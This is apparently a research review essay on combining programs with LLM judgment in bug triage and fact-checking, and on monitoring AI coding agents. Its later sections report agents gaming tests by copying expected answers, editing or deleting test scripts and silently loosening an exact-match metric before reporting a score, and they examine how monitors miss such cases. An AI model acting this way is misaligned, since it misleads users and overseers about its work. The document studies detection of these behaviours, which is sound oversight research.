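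Four bugs against none could be chance (p = 0.125 in an exact paired test), whereas BugLens's 14 against none is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0001). Still, the result gives no evidence that the model's judgment added anything to Eva's analysis. Models in Liu and Gao's experiments accepted false assurances, whereas this model made the opposite error and overruled a correct alarm.

Letting a tool decide doesn't help if the model can choose what the tool examines. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) put 60 known vulnerabilities back into operating systems for small devices. The verdict came from CBMC, which checks every possible run for memory errors, up to a set number of loop iterations. When Codex was free to write the set-up, CBMC exposed 17 of the 60. Codex often couldn't compile the real code and verified a simpler copy instead. In 14 cases, it made inaccurate assumptions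 about the surrounding code. CBMC also counts code it never reaches as free of errors, so a poor set-up can produce an impressive list of verified properties.

AutoSOUP exposed 40 of the 60 vulnerabilities. In this system, a fixed program runs the process, gives the LLM one small task at a time and checks each answer. Inaccurate assumptions about the surrounding code caused only two of the 20 misses, and in six of the 20 the rest of the program prevented the error. AutoSOUP took over two hours and cost about $3 per component, compared with ten minutes and $0.80 for Codex.

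LLM4PFA, in which a solver decides whether a path is possible, has a similar weakness. Du, Yu and colleagues traced one of the three bugs it missed to a wrongly extracted path condition. A simpler version of the system still reported that bug, but only because its solver failed, and the system keeps the alarm when that happens.

### What does a missed bug have to cost?

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT misses 14 fewer bugs than BugLens but leaves 25 more false alarms to review. If the false alarms are the only extra work, EVIDENT is the better choice when missing a bug is worse than reviewing about 1.8 extra false alarms (25/14).

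People also have to review the 14 bugs that EVIDENT keeps, which brings the total to 39 extra reviews and raises the break-even point to 2.8 reviews per bug. If a review takes ten minutes, that is 28 minutes of work per bug, which is easily worth it for a memory error in a phone's kernel. The break-even point against the cautious version of Codex is similar, at 32/11, or 2.9 reviews.

It gets harder when real bugs are rarer. Let p be the share of alarms that are real. BugLens dismisses 15.6 percentage points more of the false alarms than EVIDENT, and also 35% of the bugs, so:

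break-even cost in reviews = 1 + (0.156 / 0.35) × (1 − p) / p

| Share of alarms that are real | Break-even cost of a missed bug |
|---|---|
| 20% (this test) | 2.8 reviews |
| 10% | 5 reviews |
| 2% | 23 reviews |

This assumes that both systems keep the same error rates and that reviewers recognise every bug they see. Reviewers may not recognise them all. In Li and Pei's study, human reviewers had earlier dismissed four of 24 real bugs. If reviewers dismissed the same share of the 14 bugs, the break-even point in this test would rise from 2.8 to about 3.3 reviews.

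Differences in price and running time hardly affect the comparison. An attempt with EVIDENT costs about $0.50 in model use, similar to BugLens and less than the $1.20 for Codex. Eva takes up most of the running time, about ten minutes per alarm, but many alarms can be processed in parallel.

A team could also use both, with Eva dismissing some alarms and an LLM ranking the rest so that people review the most likely bugs first. The LLM's mistakes would then delay the review of some bugs, but wouldn't hide them as long as reviewers reach the end of the list.

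### How far does the result extend?

EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, but it may still miss some in other samples. If it dismissed 7% of real bugs, it would have about a 5% chance of missing none in 40. Testing four models doesn't provide 160 independent trials, because all four were tested on the same 40 bugs. But even at a 7% rate, EVIDENT would miss about three bugs in 40, far fewer than BugLens's 14.

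The sample is also narrow. One analyser, SUTURE, supplied 39 of the 40 bugs, and all of SUTURE's alarms in the test concerned two groups of Android drivers. Li and colleagues developed the three checks on the same 200 alarms, using harnesses from a different model. They finalised the checks before the main evaluation, but new alarms could expose mistakes that the checks don't cover.

EVIDENT's usefulness depends on the precision of its analyser, Eva. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT kept 58 false alarms. In 22 of them, the code contained enough to rule out the error, but Eva couldn't prove it. In 21, a simplified stand-in for a called function lacked a guarantee that the real function provides. Better stand-ins would let Eva dismiss more alarms without giving the LLM a larger role.

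Most importantly, the tool has to be able to answer the question. Eva can determine whether an index may fall outside an array, because the C language defines what counts as an error. It can't determine whether a hashing algorithm is too weak for passwords, the kind of problem that Xiong and Zhang's agent often dismissed. A rule listing forbidden algorithms could catch some of these cases. To detect a discount applied twice, a tool would need a specification of the correct price. Without one, an LLM or a person has to decide.

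## What does evidence do to an LLM's verdict in fact-checking?

Showing an LLM evidence usually changes its verdict on a claim, but the verdict doesn't always rest on that evidence. Models often lean toward a verdict before they read anything. They may keep it when the decisive passage is missing, and sometimes when an accurate passage contradicts it. A program can settle narrower questions, such as whether a quotation appears in its source. Deciding whether the source supports the claim still takes judgment, and strong models now fail at this far more often than they misquote.

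### Which steps are computed?

A fact-checking system takes a claim, searches for sources, selects passages and gives a verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied one called HerO, an open system that finished second in a 2024 competition. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, built another, which splits each claim into parts and checks them separately. Both mix programs with model judgments:

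| Step | HerO | CAAFC |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the claim | An LLM writes imaginary fact-checking articles about it | An LLM splits it into parts |
| Search | A formula, BM25, ranks real sources by the words they share with those articles | Google's AI Mode searches the web |
| Select | A neural network reorders the results by similarity of meaning | Gemini summarises the results |
| Judge | An LLM writes questions that the passages answer, then gives a verdict | An LLM judges each part, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts |

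Only BM25 and the final rule in CAAFC are deterministic checks in the sense that they follow explicit rules. The final rule labels a claim false if the model judges any part false, unverifiable if it judges none false but at least one unverifiable, and true otherwise. For example, "Earth is a blue, flat star" is labeled false if the model rejects any of its three parts. The rule therefore passes on the model's errors. If a model accepts each true part 95% of the time, independently, a true claim with four parts is labeled true only 81% of the time.

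The passages that HerO retrieves are raw material, selected by a program but still in the sources' own words. Computed evidence would be a program's finding about the sources, for instance that a quotation matches, that one document is older than another, that a table gives a certain figure for 2023, or that a photograph's signed metadata is intact. The summary that CAAFC receives from Gemini is a third kind of evidence, another model's account of the sources, so Gemini's misreadings and omissions are hidden from the judge.

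CAAFC also requests dated evidence in chronological order, and Eldifrawi and colleagues report that this evidence raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on three datasets. The gain is hard to interpret because the new evidence was more recent as well as better ordered, and because the researchers had first removed 375 claims on which three models, using the new evidence, all contradicted the dataset's label. That filter favours the new evidence and explains a much larger rise on one dataset, where removing 57 wrong answers from 500 raised accuracy from 78% to 88%. Some of the removed labels were probably outdated, since human annotators who examined 100 of the cases mostly preferred the new evidence.

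### Removing the evidence

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on a passage by deleting the passage and asking again. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a set of sentences. Each model answered "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" and cited the sentences it had used. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and repeated the question, doing this for four rounds.

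One example is the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the sentence stating this is removed from the evidence, a judge that relies on that evidence should answer "not enough information". Llama 3 8B instead kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

The table shows results on FEVER, a large public set of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. Every claim in the test was either supported or refuted, so a model that always abstained after the first deletion would keep 0% of its accuracy.

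| Model | Initial accuracy | Share of it kept after one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that ready-made models rely more on parametric knowledge, meaning what they learned in training, than on the evidence. Three of the four ready-made models lost more than half their accuracy after one deletion. Some of their remaining accuracy may also have come from the evidence, because a page can state the same fact in several sentences. On two other datasets, about scientific claims and COVID-19, all four models almost always abstained by the last round.

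Memory does seem to play some part, though. On three of the four datasets, deleting evidence moved Llama's internal state increasingly towards the state it has when given only the claim.

The two fine-tuned models are more revealing than the ready-made ones, because their initial accuracy is nearly identical and their behaviour is opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning showed Llama only claims with their evidence, so it never learned to abstain. REAL, the researchers' training method, uses each claim twice:

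loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough information" | claim, sentences without the evidence)

An accuracy test with complete evidence would not distinguish the resulting models. But the dependence on evidence can lower a model's score. On climate claims, the REAL model scored 75% and the ordinary one 84%.

### Replacing the evidence

Bakke and Heggelund still gave the system evidence but changed which documents it found. They ran a version of HerO with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checkers have investigated. The imaginary articles that guide the search supported the claim in one version of the pipeline, refuted it in another and gave a balanced view in a third.

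The sets of retrieved documents overlapped by 0.42 to 0.56, measured as shared documents divided by all documents in either set. If two searches return equally many documents, 59–72% of each search's results also appear in the other's. That is a smaller change than the researchers suggest when they describe about half the documents as unique to each perspective.

The overall distribution of verdicts barely changed. Compared with the original prompt, supportive articles shifted 4% of verdicts from "refuted" to "supported", and the other two versions changed no category by more than 0.8 percentage points. These totals don't show how many individual verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For one claim about a politician, the four versions produced three different verdicts, even though their top-ranked passages were mostly the same.

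When Llama judged the claims from memory, without any evidence, it answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them, compared with 2.4% in the full pipeline. The two sets of verdicts agreed on only 31% of claims. So the verdicts depended on having evidence, but the overall mix of verdicts changed little with the documents the search returned. Perhaps the important passages appeared in every version, or perhaps the judge made little use of the details. Deleting the cited passages, as Deng and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

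The study also found a bias in the search. Llama refused to write some of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19", but refused to write refuting ones for only two. BM25 treats every query the same way, so an imbalance in the queries carries over into the evidence.

### Contradicting what the model believes

The effect of a passage also depends on what the model believed beforehand. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured this with a test called PAVE in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a belief as stable if every answer was the same. They then showed the model false evidence if it had been right and accurate evidence if it had been wrong. GPT-4o made the false evidence by swapping names and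 other details or changing the meaning.

For stable beliefs, the results were:

| Model | Correct beliefs kept despite false evidence | Wrong beliefs corrected by accurate evidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 26% | −0.02 |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% | −0.35 |
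| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | −0.39 |

The margin is the sum of the first two columns minus one. The researchers' headline margins add the values for stable and unstable beliefs, so they run from +0.235 for DeepSeek-V3 to −0.661 for Llama 3 8B. A judge would score 0 if it always followed the evidence, keeping 0% of its correct beliefs and correcting 100% of its wrong ones, or if it always ignored the evidence. Only a judge that can tell good evidence from bad scores above 0, and here only DeepSeek-V3 does.

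A negative margin means that false evidence changed verdicts more often than accurate evidence did. This may only partly reflect a tendency to accept false evidence, because the claims a model gets wrong are probably harder, and the evidence GPT-4o wrote to contradict a claim may be blunter than evidence from real sources.

REAL trains a judge to follow the supplied sentences regardless of what it already knows, which is right if someone has already vetted them. PAVE instead rewards a judge for resisting false sentences, which suits evidence from an open search. Either score is hard to interpret until a builder has decided which kind of judge is needed.

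A model's accuracy without evidence doesn't predict how well it resists false evidence. From memory, Qwen3-32B judged 88% of claims correctly and DeepSeek-V3 judged 64% correctly. When each was shown false evidence on the claims it had got right, both fell to 45%. Larger models may do better, since Llama 3's margin rose to 0.50 at 70 billion parameters.

The ranking changes again for events after the models' training. Sun, Shang and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims from 2024 and 2025 that the models had initially got wrong. When given accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B still got 3% wrong, DeepSeek-V3 43% and Phi-4 75%. All these claims were true, so a model that accepts whatever evidence it is given does very well on this test.

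One remedy is to ask repeatedly, with and without the evidence, and to compare how steady the answers are. Let pᵢ be the probability of "true" in run i, and let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%. Then:

instability = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

The result is zero when every run gives the same probability. The method uses the answer based on evidence unless the model's own belief is clearly steadier. When half of the evidence was false, its accuracy was 57–63% on six models, the best of the methods tested for four of them and second best for the other two. That is still poor, and a steady belief can be false. Steadiness also only partly predicts whether accurate evidence will change a model's belief. In the main test, evidence corrected every model's unstable wrong beliefs more often than its stable ones, but for recent events it corrected the stable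 ones more often in Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How much of the source should the judge see?

More text can give the judge more information, but it also gives it more to search through. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by placing the relevant evidence within irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested five open models on three sets of claims, using prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the evidence at eleven different positions.

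The models were right 53–83% of the time when given only the claim. Adding evidence without filler raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, a set of Wikipedia claims, but by 10 or fewer on the other two sets. Longer prompts generally lowered accuracy, and accuracy was usually higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt than when it was in between.

On FEVEROUS, Llama 3.1 70B scored 62% without evidence and 82% with it. Placing the evidence 70% of the way through an 8,000-token prompt removed almost all of that gain, lowering the score to 64%. Qwen2.5 7B did worse with evidence in the middle of the longest prompt (52%, about chance) than with no evidence (62%). Qwen3-32B was the most stable. Newer models may handle such lengths better. The filler text was pages about llamas, a poor stand-in for a scientific paper, in which the text around the evidence is relevant.

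A builder can at least keep the verdict from depending on a single passage order. The judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) can answer the same prompt five times, with the passages reordered each time, and a vote among the five answers then decides the verdict.

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, made the comparison with real papers. They used 84 false health claims, each of which cites a genuine study and misrepresents it. Models saw the full study, only passages relevant to the claim, or nothing but the claim. With a detailed prompt, they called this share of the claims incorrect:

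| Model | No evidence | Selected passages | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 77% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 48% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 67% | 76% |

GPT-5 did better with full studies and Qwen3-32B with selected passages, but the differences were five claims or fewer. With a shorter prompt, each model did better with the other kind of input. The prompt mattered more than the amount of text. With full studies, the detailed prompt raised GPT-5's score from 33% to 75%.

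Every model rejected more false claims with no evidence than when it was given any. The test contained no true claims, so it can't show whether the models were better judges without evidence or just more inclined to say "incorrect". They may also have seen published rebuttals in training. Still, the evidence seems to have misled some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 13% of the false claims from memory and 39% after reading the full study. A paper on the same drug and disease as the claim can seem to support it unless the reader notices that, say, the study was too small to justify the conclusion.

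### What does a provenance check settle?

All 84 of those claims would pass a check that the cited study exists. Such checks answer a narrow question, and a failure often has an innocent explanation:

| Check | What a pass establishes | Innocent causes of a failure | What is left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation look-up | A database lists a matching work | A gap in the database, a formatting error | Whether the work supports the claim |
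| Quotation match | The words are in the source | A different edition, a changed symbol | Whether the words support the whole claim |
| Date comparison | One source is older than another | A missing date | Whether the newer source overrides the older |
| Table look-up | A cell contains this number | A renamed row, a different unit | Whether it is the right row, year and definition |
| Signed media metadata | The signed data is unchanged | A screenshot that dropped the metadata | Whether the picture shows what the caption claims |

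To check a citation, the pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) first looks up the work's identifier, if there is one. It then searches two scholarly databases by title and scores up to five candidates from each search against the citation. It labels the citation "existing", "fabricated" or, because no database is complete, "unresolved". *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1% of a huge collection of references by title similarity. An LLM cleaned the rest, which were then searched for again. Some real works still had no match, so the study estimates how much the unmatched share has risen since LLMs appeared and does not label individual references as fake.

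The clearest test of a quotation check is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*. They had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from the same sections of four medical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program looked for each quotation in the section it cited, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis. An LLM judge then read the question, the claim and its verified quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported every point. Five of the models show the range:

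| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported anywhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

The quotation check was useful for Claude Haiku 4.5, which misquoted often. Nearly every claim from the stronger models passed, so passing was weak evidence of support. A claim with a verified quotation had a 77% chance of being fully supported if it came from GPT-5.4 and a 38% chance if it came from Claude Opus 5.

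In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation contained the dose and the purpose without the starting week. According to a second LLM search, the missing support was usually elsewhere in the sections (last column). So most of these claims were not invented, but a reader who saw only the quotation could not confirm them.

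The support column depends on an LLM's judgment, which a string match cannot replace. On a sample of 70 cases, the judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. (Both annotators were authors of the paper.)

The opposite design, having an LLM do the string match by reading, works badly. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real legal citations and changed either the case or only the page number. The models saw the text of the cited page, or of the whole document if the citation gave no page. They caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs.

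Many of these passages contained quotations. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for such a passage, the page lacked the quoted words 92% of the time. In one case, the page was about competition between Atlantic City casinos, and GPT-5 invented a sentence about reading statements in context and attributed it to the page.

Telling the models to look for the quoted words and to check the specific page helped, but it also made them more likely to flag any citation, valid or not. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 69% of wrong pages, up from 56%, but its false alarms on valid citations rose from 12% to 17%. A program could do the search without changing how readily the models flag citations in general, but it would raise false alarms of its own if it searched the wrong document. In the casino example, the quoted words come from a second case that cites the casino case, so they might be missing from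 the correct page as well. Verma does not report how often a string search would fail on valid citations, and a builder would need that figure before using one to reject citations.

Designers must also choose how strictly a quotation has to match its source. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research is new, withdraws an LLM's verdict that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty if the LLM offers no verified quotation. Its matching is approximate and builds on the ratio 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words or symbols and T is the total in both texts. Approximate matching can tolerate serious differences as well as trivial ones. If a source states that "the drug does not reduce mortality in patients over 65" and the quotation leaves out "not", the ratio is 18/19, or about 0.95. The system accepts quotations with a confidence score above 0.6.

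*Understanding before verifying* (2026) repairs evidence by matching it to the source. When its LLM returns a shortened or reworded sentence, a program finds the original by exact match, then by substring, then by shared words. Fewer than 0.1% of sentences had no match. A judge that receives the original can see a "not" that the LLM left out.

For pictures and video, the main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that publishes it. A camera or editing program attaches signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A valid signature shows that those statements are unaltered, but not that they are true (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). It also doesn't cover the caption, so a genuine, correctly signed photograph of a 2019 flood can be presented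 as showing a flood this week. The judge might catch this by comparing the signed date with the claim.

Missing metadata is even weaker evidence, because screenshots and most upload services remove it. If a program reports only "no valid credentials", a judge could mistake an ordinary screenshot for a forgery. A better report would distinguish an invalid signature from a missing one, and would not count a missing one against the picture.

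## Should a monitor of AI agents read the transcript or a structured record of it?

A monitor usually does better with a structured record of an agent's work than with the plain transcript, but only if the record keeps the original text and helps the monitor relate it to the user's request. Structure alone is not enough, since most monitors in the main comparison did worse with a second kind of graph than with plain access to the files.

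### Why long transcripts are hard to monitor

A coding agent's transcript has a few important decisions scattered among file listings, test logs and progress notes. The 100 real sessions that Sun and colleagues collected for their benchmark of monitors average about 54,000 tokens, and the longest has over 300,000. The evidence for a single problem may also be spread across the transcript, with the user's instruction near the start, the tool call that violates it in the middle and a positive final report at the end. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a full transcript can obscure the relevant evidence, but also that analyzing structure alone may miss semantic failures. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, a log gives the order of events, but working out what depended on what requires a graph.

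Longer sessions hurt some monitors much more than others. Xu lengthened the data-leak test from 2 turns to 64. When monitors had two runs and a rule for comparing them, two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict this drop. When monitors had only one transcript, in which the leak left no trace, all seven stayed at chance at every length.

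A judge that knows a run failed may still not find where. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 identified the failing step in 2–4% of cases when given the whole log. A system that structured the log and ran small checks on its parts reached 28–31%, but because it changed more than the log's structure, the comparison doesn't show how much the structure contributed.

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave models logs of failed runs by teams of agents and asked which agent first went wrong and at which step. In one condition, a program that used no LLM had grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the text.

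| Model | Right step, raw log | Right step, grouped log |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 49% |

The grouping more than doubled the weaker models' scores. Claude Opus 5's score rose by three runs out of 125, but it named the right agent in five fewer runs. It probably works out most of this structure without the grouping.

Opus 5 gained more from a graph in which an LLM had noted what each step took from earlier ones (52%), and most from exploring such a graph while consulting the original log (55%). Because an LLM can misdescribe a run, Bakish and colleagues told the model to shift the blame to an earlier step only if it could confirm the link in the log itself.

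### A graph built without an LLM

Sun and colleagues avoid that risk because ordinary code builds their graph of demands, actions and responses, which they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a transcript, the program works in four steps:

1. It cuts the transcript into units. Each paragraph of an agent's reply is a unit, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every unit keeps its original text, an identifier and its position.
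2. It groups each demand with its actions and response into a behaviour. It relies on explicit links such as tool-call identifiers and replies, and does not interpret the text.
3. It groups behaviours by task and links a task to any earlier one that it cites, as well as to the one before it.
4. It prints the result for the monitor, with the latest task marked as current and the others as history.

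For the agent that quietly replaces exact matching with a looser comparison, one behaviour in the graph might look like this:

| Role | Unit | Original text |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | User message | "Report the exact-match score" |
| Action | Tool call 14 | Edit to `score.py` that replaces `==` with a similarity function |
| Response | Reply 9 | "Evaluation finished. Score: 0.81" |

These three items might be pages apart in the transcript. The graph puts them side by side, but the program doesn't detect the problem, so the monitor still has to notice that a similarity score is not an exact-match score.

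For a code project, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result, and the links show which functions call each other or pass data. The program ranks the files by how well they match the task description, and the monitor chooses which to open. It then sees the functions that the description mentions, their direct neighbours in the graph and the matching passages of the description.

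The identifiers and positions let others check the monitor's work. The monitor has to cite the units or lines that support its finding, a program rejects citations to anything the monitor was never shown, and a user can open the original at the cited place. The link to the original also matters because the graph omits some of it, for instance user messages with no agent action or reply attached.

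### What AgentMonBench measures

Sun and colleagues tested the graph on their own benchmark, AgentMonBench, which has three parts:

| Part | What the monitor gets | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 100 code projects whose descriptions have lost 484 requirements in total | Important behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | 100 code projects with complete descriptions, each with five altered behaviours | The five alterations |
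| FeedbackTrace | 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something | The decision behind the objection, and the evidence for it |

In SpecGAP, a deleted requirement might be the rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of models. Each SilentSwap alteration passes all the project's existing tests but fails a new test written to expose it. In one FeedbackTrace session, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

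Only FeedbackTrace uses transcripts. The other two parts show whether a graph helps a monitor inspect code that an agent might leave behind, which is a different task.

Eight models served as monitors, two with light reasoning and six with none. For SilentSwap, the table shows the overlap between the lines a monitor named and the lines that were altered, on a scale from 0 to 1. For FeedbackTrace, it shows the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

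| Monitor | SilentSwap: raw files | RepoGraph | Behaviour graph | FeedbackTrace: raw transcript | Behaviour graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 54% | 60% |
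| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 34% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 51% | 57% |

The behaviour graph beat raw access in 67 of 72 comparisons across the benchmark's nine measures. The gains were smaller for transcripts than for code, and on transcripts the graph led to correct evidence in about six more sessions out of 100 on average.

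The graph did not always improve a monitor's explanations, even when it helped the monitor find the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra cited correct evidence more often with the graph but did slightly worse at describing the decision (0.508 with the graph, 0.513 without). GPT-5.6 Sol located SilentSwap's alterations much better with the graph but explained them no better. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was slightly worse with the graph at recognising SpecGAP's missing requirements. These descriptive scores come from two LLM judges, which disagreed in 8 of 48 cases about whether the graph had helped.

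### Why the other graph did worse

RepoGraph shows which functions contain or call which others. Sun and colleagues adapted it from a tool that helps coding agents navigate a project. The monitor scored lower with RepoGraph than with raw access in 41 of 48 comparisons, although RepoGraph also gave it original code with line numbers.

A likely reason is that RepoGraph ignores the task description. The researchers removed this guidance from their own graph as well, leaving the behaviours and links in place. Subtracting the losses they report gives these SilentSwap scores:

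| Monitor | Raw files | Full behaviour graph | Graph without task guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Without guidance, all three models did worse with the graph than with plain files, and they also scored lower at locating SpecGAP's missing requirements. A map of the code apparently helps a monitor only if it also shows which parts are relevant to the user's request. Anyone who builds a structured record should compare it with raw access before relying on it.

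### Length, false alarms and misread evidence

The graph helped most reliably with long transcripts. Sun and colleagues split the FeedbackTrace sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results of three monitors. With raw transcripts, the monitors cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions (up to about 17,000 tokens) but only 42% of the longest (over 47,000). The graph raised the figure for the longest sessions to 53%, and all three monitors improved. Results for the other two groups were mixed. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on medium-length sessions and Kimi K3 on the shortest. Each group has only 33 or 34 sessions, and long sessions may be harder for reasons other than length.

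These tests measure only how well a monitor finds a problem that exists, so the researchers also tested monitors on a mix of 50 sessions that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not. Each cell below gives the share of sessions with such a decision that the monitor flagged, then the share of sessions without one that it flagged (the false alarm rate).

| Monitor | Raw transcript | Behaviour graph |
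|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 54% / 16% |

With raw transcripts, balanced accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing. The graph raised it to 0.69 for GLM-5.3 and 0.64 for Kimi K3, but only to 0.55 for Luna, which flagged nearly everything with either input. The accuracy gains are a stronger argument for the graph than the gains in citing evidence, because users soon stop reading a monitor that interrupts them in every session.

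Most of the remaining errors were errors of judgment. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitor had been given the relevant code in roughly 70–80% of the traced failures. In FeedbackTrace, it had the relevant events in every case, because the view includes nearly the whole session. Better organisation can reduce search time, but a monitor may still read the right passage and miss why it matters. More reasoning might help with that, but this experiment used little or none.

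### Catching agents that game their tests

A program can also summarise an agent's work by checking its effects, such as which tests pass and which files have changed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared two such checks with LLM judges as ways to catch coding agents that pass tests without solving the problem, a form of reward hacking.

The researchers used 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, the agent worked in a folder with the problem statement, a file for its solution, the test cases and the script that runs them. It could read and edit every file, so it could copy expected answers into its solution or rewrite the script. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem.

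| Method | What it examines | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The solution's output on the held-back cases | Solutions that pass all visible tests but fail a hidden one |
| Edit detection | The test files before and after | Any change or deletion |
| LLM judge | The problem statement and the final solution | Code that seems written to fit the tests |

The judge saw neither the transcript nor the tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected valid answers or contained errors, and some of these were almost impossible to pass honestly. The other 145 were unambiguous.

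The researchers compared seven LLM judges on 308 submissions from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which each made one submission per problem. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no cases, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model, Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. On ambiguous problems, where it was often debatable what counted as gaming, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases.

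This record is less impressive than it looks, because there were so few true cases to catch. The paper reports 12 among the 308 submissions, but its figures for the two agents add up to 11, and only four of those were on unambiguous problems. Reviewers also looked mainly at submissions that a judge or another check had flagged, so a case that fooled every method would not appear in the count. Contest problems are also short. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a 4.6% false alarm rate when GPT-5 judged more complex tasks, compared with 1% here.

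Hidden tests produced errors in both directions. Across Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven gamed the tests, and three used a heuristic, a shortcut that works for many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case.

Three more heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every hidden test. One of the agent's heuristics solved small inputs by brute force and returned 0 for all large ones. If 0 is correct for most large inputs, a few extra tests may not expose the trick, but anyone who reads the code can see it. Some attempts to copy in answers failed the visible tests, so a method applied only to solutions that pass those tests would miss these attempts.

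Edit detection, the most literal of the three, flagged six cases in which Gemini had deleted the test script (the paper's appendix counts five). In each case the solution was correct, and Gemini had run the tests successfully before deleting the file, apparently to tidy up. It also flagged one real edit, in which Gemini had removed the script's time limit, but that solution passed the original tests too. Copied answers, the main form of gaming, leave the test files untouched, so edit detection could not catch them.

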